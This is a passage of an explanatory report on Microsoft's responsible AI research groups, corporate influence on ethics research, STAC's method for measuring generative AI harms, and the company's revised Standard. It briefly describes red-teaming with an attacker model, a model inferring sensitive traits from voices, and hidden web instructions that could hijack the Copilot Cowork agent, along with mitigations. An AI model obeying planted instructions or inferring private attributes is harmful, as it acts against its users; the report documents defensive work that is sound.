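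But Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure, also oversaw Microsoft Research, so FATE was under his control even though it was outside the product organization. Its small size, its reputation among academics or its members' roles in Aether could each explain its survival equally well.

Doing research has not reliably protected AI ethics staff at other companies either. Bove reports that Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022 while the team was researching political bias. Its members had expected the cut and hurried to publish months of work first. In 2020 Google blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, its leading AI ethics researchers, on the risks of large language models. Both were soon out of the company, for reasons that Google and the researchers disputed. Gebru had earlier been a postdoctoral researcher at FATE, according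 to MITCNC's *Timnit Gebru*.

### Can a company's own ethics research be independent?

FATE's survival raises a different worry, that a company may keep ethics researchers because they are good for its image. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Tobacco companies paid for plenty of sound science, but much of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking, and they pointed to the spending as proof of their good intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla include Microsoft among the technology companies and count it as a sponsor of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in two of the three years they examined. They argue that the money creates a bias whether or not anyone intends it. They do not claim that the technology companies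 mean to distort research, since the tobacco industry's motives became clear only through litigation.

They were mainly concerned with universities. FATE's members are Microsoft employees and say so on their papers. This makes the conflict of interest easier to see, but a salary also ties them to the company more closely than a grant would.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) also discusses company scientists, who usually sign nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. A company can therefore release flattering results and withhold the rest, so the overall picture can be misleading even if every published paper is correct. Choices of method can have the same effect. Meta's researchers once accepted a benefit to users' well-being at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. In a later study of the 2020 election, people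 who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Trump. The researchers treated this result as not significant because its significance value was 0.076 after a stricter correction, though it would have passed the earlier threshold.

People in FATE's field have similar doubts. One participant in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the conference, said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Another feared that companies would adopt parts of the work that barely help anyone and gain "a false sense of legitimacy". *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier research that found conflicts of interest in the conference's peer review, but also evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can study newer questions. Experts in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) questioned the neutrality of industry research, but the study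 also stressed that companies have unmatched access to data from systems in use.

FATE can partly answer the charge that it only improved Microsoft's image. It had an open publications policy, and its members have published results that were awkward for the company, such as the problems they found with InterpretML, Microsoft's own tool. Their work also shaped rules that Microsoft's engineers have to follow.

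This is a better answer to the charge that the research is only for show than to the charge of bias. Researchers who help write a company's rules acquire a stake in those rules, and outsiders, not FATE, published the racial gap in Microsoft's speech recognition. Outsiders also can't tell from an open publications policy which questions researchers decided not to pursue. At Google, the mathematician El Mahdi El Mhamdi had to release a critical paper through his university after the company refused to let him publish it, and he later resigned, citing "research censorship". If Microsoft ever discouraged a FATE project, outsiders would probably learn of it only if a researcher spoke up.

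## Measuring generative AI and rewriting the Standard, 2022 to 2026

Most of the tests in version 2 of the Standard assumed that evaluators could tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, an evaluator can count the words a speech recognizer gets wrong for each group of speakers. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound on request, and there is no single right output to compare the results with. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a nurse, thousands of different stories would be acceptable. One story with a female nurse doesn't show a stereotype, though a thousand stories in which every nurse is a woman might. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a stereotype before they can measure how often stereotypes appear.

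*Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a feature by Ray that Microsoft published in September 2024, describes how this changed Hanna Wallach's work. She had started out testing whether models could find the cats in an image or predict how viewers would rate a movie, but was now trying to measure "fuzzy human concepts" such as fairness and psychological safety. Version 2 of the Standard gave product teams little help with these. It told them to set numerical limits on gaps in quality of service and in the allocation of opportunities, but didn't tell them to do so for stereotyping or demeaning people.

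### STAC and the first generative products

Wallach founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) in 2022. Microsoft Research's *STAC* describes it as a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists who form part of the "research pillar" of the company's responsible AI work. STAC measures the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems. FATE's members choose their own questions, but STAC is explicitly required to put its research into practice with other teams at Microsoft.

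STAC and FATE overlap. Wallach leads STAC and, according to her Microsoft Research profile, also belongs to FATE. STAC's main paper on measurement has 20 authors, 17 of them at Microsoft Research, including Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of FATE. FATE has continued as a separate group, and its page still listed its long-standing New York members in May 2026.

Knowledge also moved from products to research. Chad Atalla joined Microsoft as an applied scientist working on language features, and started a small responsible AI team there. According to Microsoft Research's *Chad Atalla*, they built the first version of the risk measurement framework that Microsoft used for the initial release of Bing Chat, its chatbot based on GPT-4. Atalla then moved to STAC and became a co-author of its measurement method. The source is a staff profile, so it gives Atalla's perspective, and it doesn't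 explain how the framework worked. But it does show that Microsoft's way of measuring generative AI did not begin with STAC, since a product team had to measure a chatbot before STAC published its method.

Aether advised on the same generation of systems through its Laser studies of GitHub Copilot and GPT-4. According to *Aether Committee*, such studies identify potentially harmful behaviors and recommend safeguards, further research and follow-up work, and senior leaders see the results. Eric Horvitz's page calls the two studies influential, but it doesn't list their recommendations, name the experts or report which advice the teams took.

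Another Aether project had an effect on Microsoft's products that is easier to trace. In 2019 a team began working on ways to certify where a photo or recording came from, because AI was making convincing fakes easier to produce. The project led Microsoft to co-found Project Origin with the BBC, the CBC and The New York Times, and later a wider coalition, C2PA, which maintains a technical standard that other companies can also use to record the source and history of digital content. By 2023 Microsoft was using the standard to attach these records automatically to images from Bing Image Creator, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

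### From a vague concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues set out STAC's method in *Position* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent decades measuring concepts like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and which people define in different ways. The paper adapts a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001.

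The framework distinguishes four things that evaluators often conflate. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to an idea. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things an evaluator can observe. *Measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures used to apply that definition, such as instructions for people who label text. The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

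Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot demeans disabled people. Its first step, systematization, is to narrow the concept. The team might begin with a published definition that covers dehumanizing or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. This is still too vague, because two readers could apply it to the same sentence and disagree. So the team turns to research in fields such as sociolinguistics and social psychology for specific patterns of language, for example:

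- equating the group with an animal, or calling for its members to be treated like animals;
- equating the group with an object, or giving it an object's qualities;
- equating the group with a disease or disorder.

The team then defines an indicator for each pattern, which is simply the number of times the pattern occurs in an output, and decides how to combine the indicators. In the paper's example, the evaluator adds them up:

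$$D(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(o)$$

Here *o* is one output, *K* is the number of patterns and *n<sub>k</sub>(o)* is the number of times pattern *k* occurs in that output. An output that compares disabled people to objects once and to a disease twice would score 3. To measure a set of outputs, the team adds up the scores.

Even this simple sum involves a judgment, because it gives every pattern the same weight. Two passing comparisons to objects therefore count for more than one call to treat people like animals. A team could choose different weights but would have to justify them. Because the rule is written down, someone who has never trained a model can see it and object to it.

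The next step is operationalization, in which the team has to decide who will find the patterns. It could choose sociolinguists, who know the language; disabled people, who know the experience; or crowdworkers, who are cheaper but may need more training. Whoever does the labeling needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, which the team should test in a pilot study to find ambiguities. The team could also train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to find the patterns automatically. It may have to revise its definition because of practical limits.

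Then the team applies the instrument to a set of outputs, and the choice of outputs affects what the scores mean. Replies to people trying to provoke the chatbot show what it can be made to say, while a random sample of ordinary conversations better reflects what most users see.

The last step, interrogation, is to check whether the scores mean what the team thinks they mean. The paper offers seven tests of validity:

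| Kind of validity | Question | Check for demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and instrument look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and does the instrument match it? | Disabled people point out a missing pattern |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other sound measures of the same or a similar concept? | Compare human labels with a classifier's |
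| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? | Make sure the score isn't just picking up hostile text |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what is already known? | See whether they support the known link with user complaints |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts? | See whether high scores go with prompts that mention the group |
| Consequential | What are the effects of measuring? | Ask whether a filter would block disabled people writing about their own lives |

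The missing pattern in the second row is calling disabled people "inspirational". It sounds like praise, so a test for hostile or negative language would probably miss it. In 2023 STAC worked with the team of Microsoft's chief accessibility officer to define fair representation of disabled people, and consulted community leaders about how disabled people experience AI.

Wallach and colleagues contrast their method with two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In both, the researchers move almost directly from a general definition to asking crowdworkers for examples or labels. The crowdworkers have to decide for themselves what counts as a stereotype, and may disagree about whether a true generalization about a group can be one. A model's score then depends partly on which crowdworkers the researchers hired.

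The same problem affects other risks. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, evaluators must decide how long a matching passage has to be, such as 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and whether a translation counts. These choices can change the result, which matters in disputes over privacy or copyright.

Some engineers object that they already check their tests against labeled examples. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is a very narrow check, since the labels could rest on the same poor definition as the tests. They answer "Correct" to the objection that their method would take a lot of work, and argue that any serious improvement would. The stronger objection is that they argue mainly from examples. They don't compare products evaluated in this way with products evaluated in the usual way, so they can't show that the extra work prevents more harm. Wallach,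 Desai and colleagues (2024) concede in an earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, that understanding a problem better does not automatically lead to better policy.

### How measurements reach products

Wallach's team at Microsoft takes up risks found by customers, researchers, product and policy staff, or the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. For example, an image generator might show only women in kitchens or only men as chief executives. The team defines the problem and measures how widespread it is to help engineers design a fix, then measures again to see whether the fix worked. The results also help leaders decide whether a system is ready for release, although Ray gives no example of a release that the measurements delayed or stopped.

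People can't label enough conversations to do this for every product, so Microsoft has automated much of the work. Wallach's team helped to develop the safety evaluations in Azure AI Studio, a service for companies that build their own AI applications. Microsoft describes an automated process with three parts:

1. The system under test, such as a customer's chatbot.
2. A second model, which plays a user trying to get harmful content out of it.
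3. A third model, which labels the replies according to guidelines written by human experts.

The result is the share of test data that contains harmful content. If the third model flagged 12 of 400 replies, the rate would be 3%. Experts check the labels against human ratings. By 2025 customers could run automated tests for hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm, copyrighted material and several other risks.

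The third model is the weak point. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), STAC itself has found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations that use one AI system to judge another, and similar problems with common measures of how often attacks on a model succeed. Checking the AI judge against human labels helps, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a remark is demeaning, so a judge that matches most labelers could still miss what the group concerned finds offensive.

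The 2025 report includes a good example of measuring, fixing and measuring again, though it doesn't attribute the work to STAC. Red teamers found that Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, most often their personality or where they came from. When the developers added an instruction not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. However, the instruction is separate from the model, and Phi-4 is open, so an outside developer could presumably leave it out.

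After measuring a risk, a team still has to decide what to do about it. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in fall 2025, Microsoft's developers found that it sometimes added children to scenes when nobody had explicitly asked for them. They made the child safety filter more sensitive, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures, because they judged the possible harm serious enough to justify it.

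In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, a free tool based on STAC's framework. A developer describes how an AI system should behave, for example that an agent must get approval before spending money. ASSERT breaks this description down into a list of specific behaviors, generates test cases, runs them and scores the results. Microsoft also has an internal tool that automates systematization, with policy and domain experts involved.

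This should make careful evaluation much less work, but it could weaken the part of the method that Wallach and colleagues emphasize most. They separated definitions from instruments partly so that people outside machine learning, including members of marginalized groups, could argue over the definitions. If a model drafts the definition and Microsoft's experts approve it, those people may never see it. ASSERT at least produces a list that others can inspect, unlike an evaluation that reports only a score.

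### The re-engineered Standard

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to its rules in 2023, then issued guidance on newer features such as long-term memory and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). In February 2025 it published a separate framework for the most capable models. The 2026 report, published in September, describes a Standard that the company had "re-engineered" over the previous year to bring these pieces together.

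| | Version 2, 2022 | Re-engineered Standard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Six principles and 17 goals | Requirements to identify, measure and manage risks, by type of technology |
| Scope | AI systems that Microsoft builds | Also other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers |
| People involved | Core group of more than 30 | More than 80 employees from more than 30 teams |

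The main part, the Developer Chapter, divides Microsoft's technology into models, platform services and applications. A model such as MAI-Image-2 generates pictures, a platform such as Foundry lets developers build with it, and an application such as Bing Image Creator makes it available to users. Each category has core requirements that always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as when a product uses an agent or a very capable model.

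A team begins by working out what its technology can do and which scenarios it falls under. For example, a team building a chatbot that remembers users between conversations must meet both the core requirements for applications and the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires measures to stop a chatbot from acting like a person and to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger protection for young users. Microsoft can change these scenario rules without rewriting the whole Standard.

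A second part, the Deployer Chapter, covers applications that Microsoft gets from other companies. Teams must assess the application and the risks of using it, tell users about its limits, and watch for problems after launch. Microsoft can't control how another company built the product, so these rules focus on whether and how to use it.

Research probably also shaped the 2026 Sensitive Interactions Policy. In 2024 Microsoft's researchers studied the psychological effects of using chatbots for emotional support. They recommended reminding users that the system isn't human and directing them to help when sensitive subjects came up. ORA's Sensitive Uses team worked with these researchers on early guidance for engineers, and such guidance often informs formal policy. The 2026 policy addresses the same issues. Microsoft doesn't state that the study led to the policy, but the sequence makes it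 likely.

Law was a more visible influence. Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to test the new structure, and spoke with outside experts. By contrast, the 2026 report has no equivalent of the 2022 Reference Guide, which matched papers to particular requirements. It also doesn't list the individual fairness requirements, so it doesn't show whether teams must still set a maximum performance gap between groups.

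### More reviews

The number of cases helps explain why Microsoft wanted rules that teams could apply more easily. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, compared with just over 1,300 in 2024. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews, which examine more closely the uses that could seriously affect people's safety, opportunities or rights. That is almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 submitted since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

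Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through one of these reviews. The reviewers identified several risks, including that hidden instructions in a web page or document could take control of the agent. Cowork's developers tested for these risks and limited the agent to data the user could already see. They also made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission.

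To handle more generative AI cases, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. This saves effort on low-risk products, but a wrong answer could mean a risky product faces only the requirements for low-risk ones. Microsoft has added quality checks but doesn't report how often they catch mistakes. As in earlier years, it also doesn't report how many proposals it turned down.

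### Which groups Microsoft credits

In its 2025 report, Microsoft lists Aether among the teams that carry out "critical functions" in managing AI risks, and credits STAC with the measurement framework. The report's sections on governance, measurement and research don't mention FATE. The 2026 report says Microsoft's automated evaluations are grounded in STAC's work, and names neither FATE nor Aether. It includes responsible AI researchers among the 80 or more employees who shaped the new Standard, but doesn't identify their groups.

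The report does not name FATE, but ideas from the group's members are present under STAC's name, at least in the work on measurement. The first paper that Microsoft cites in support of its evaluations is by Wallach and colleagues, including Barocas and Wortman Vaughan. The report offers no comparable evidence that FATE's members contributed to the Standard itself. Aether's absence is harder to interpret, because a company may still consult an advisory committee that it leaves out of a public report.
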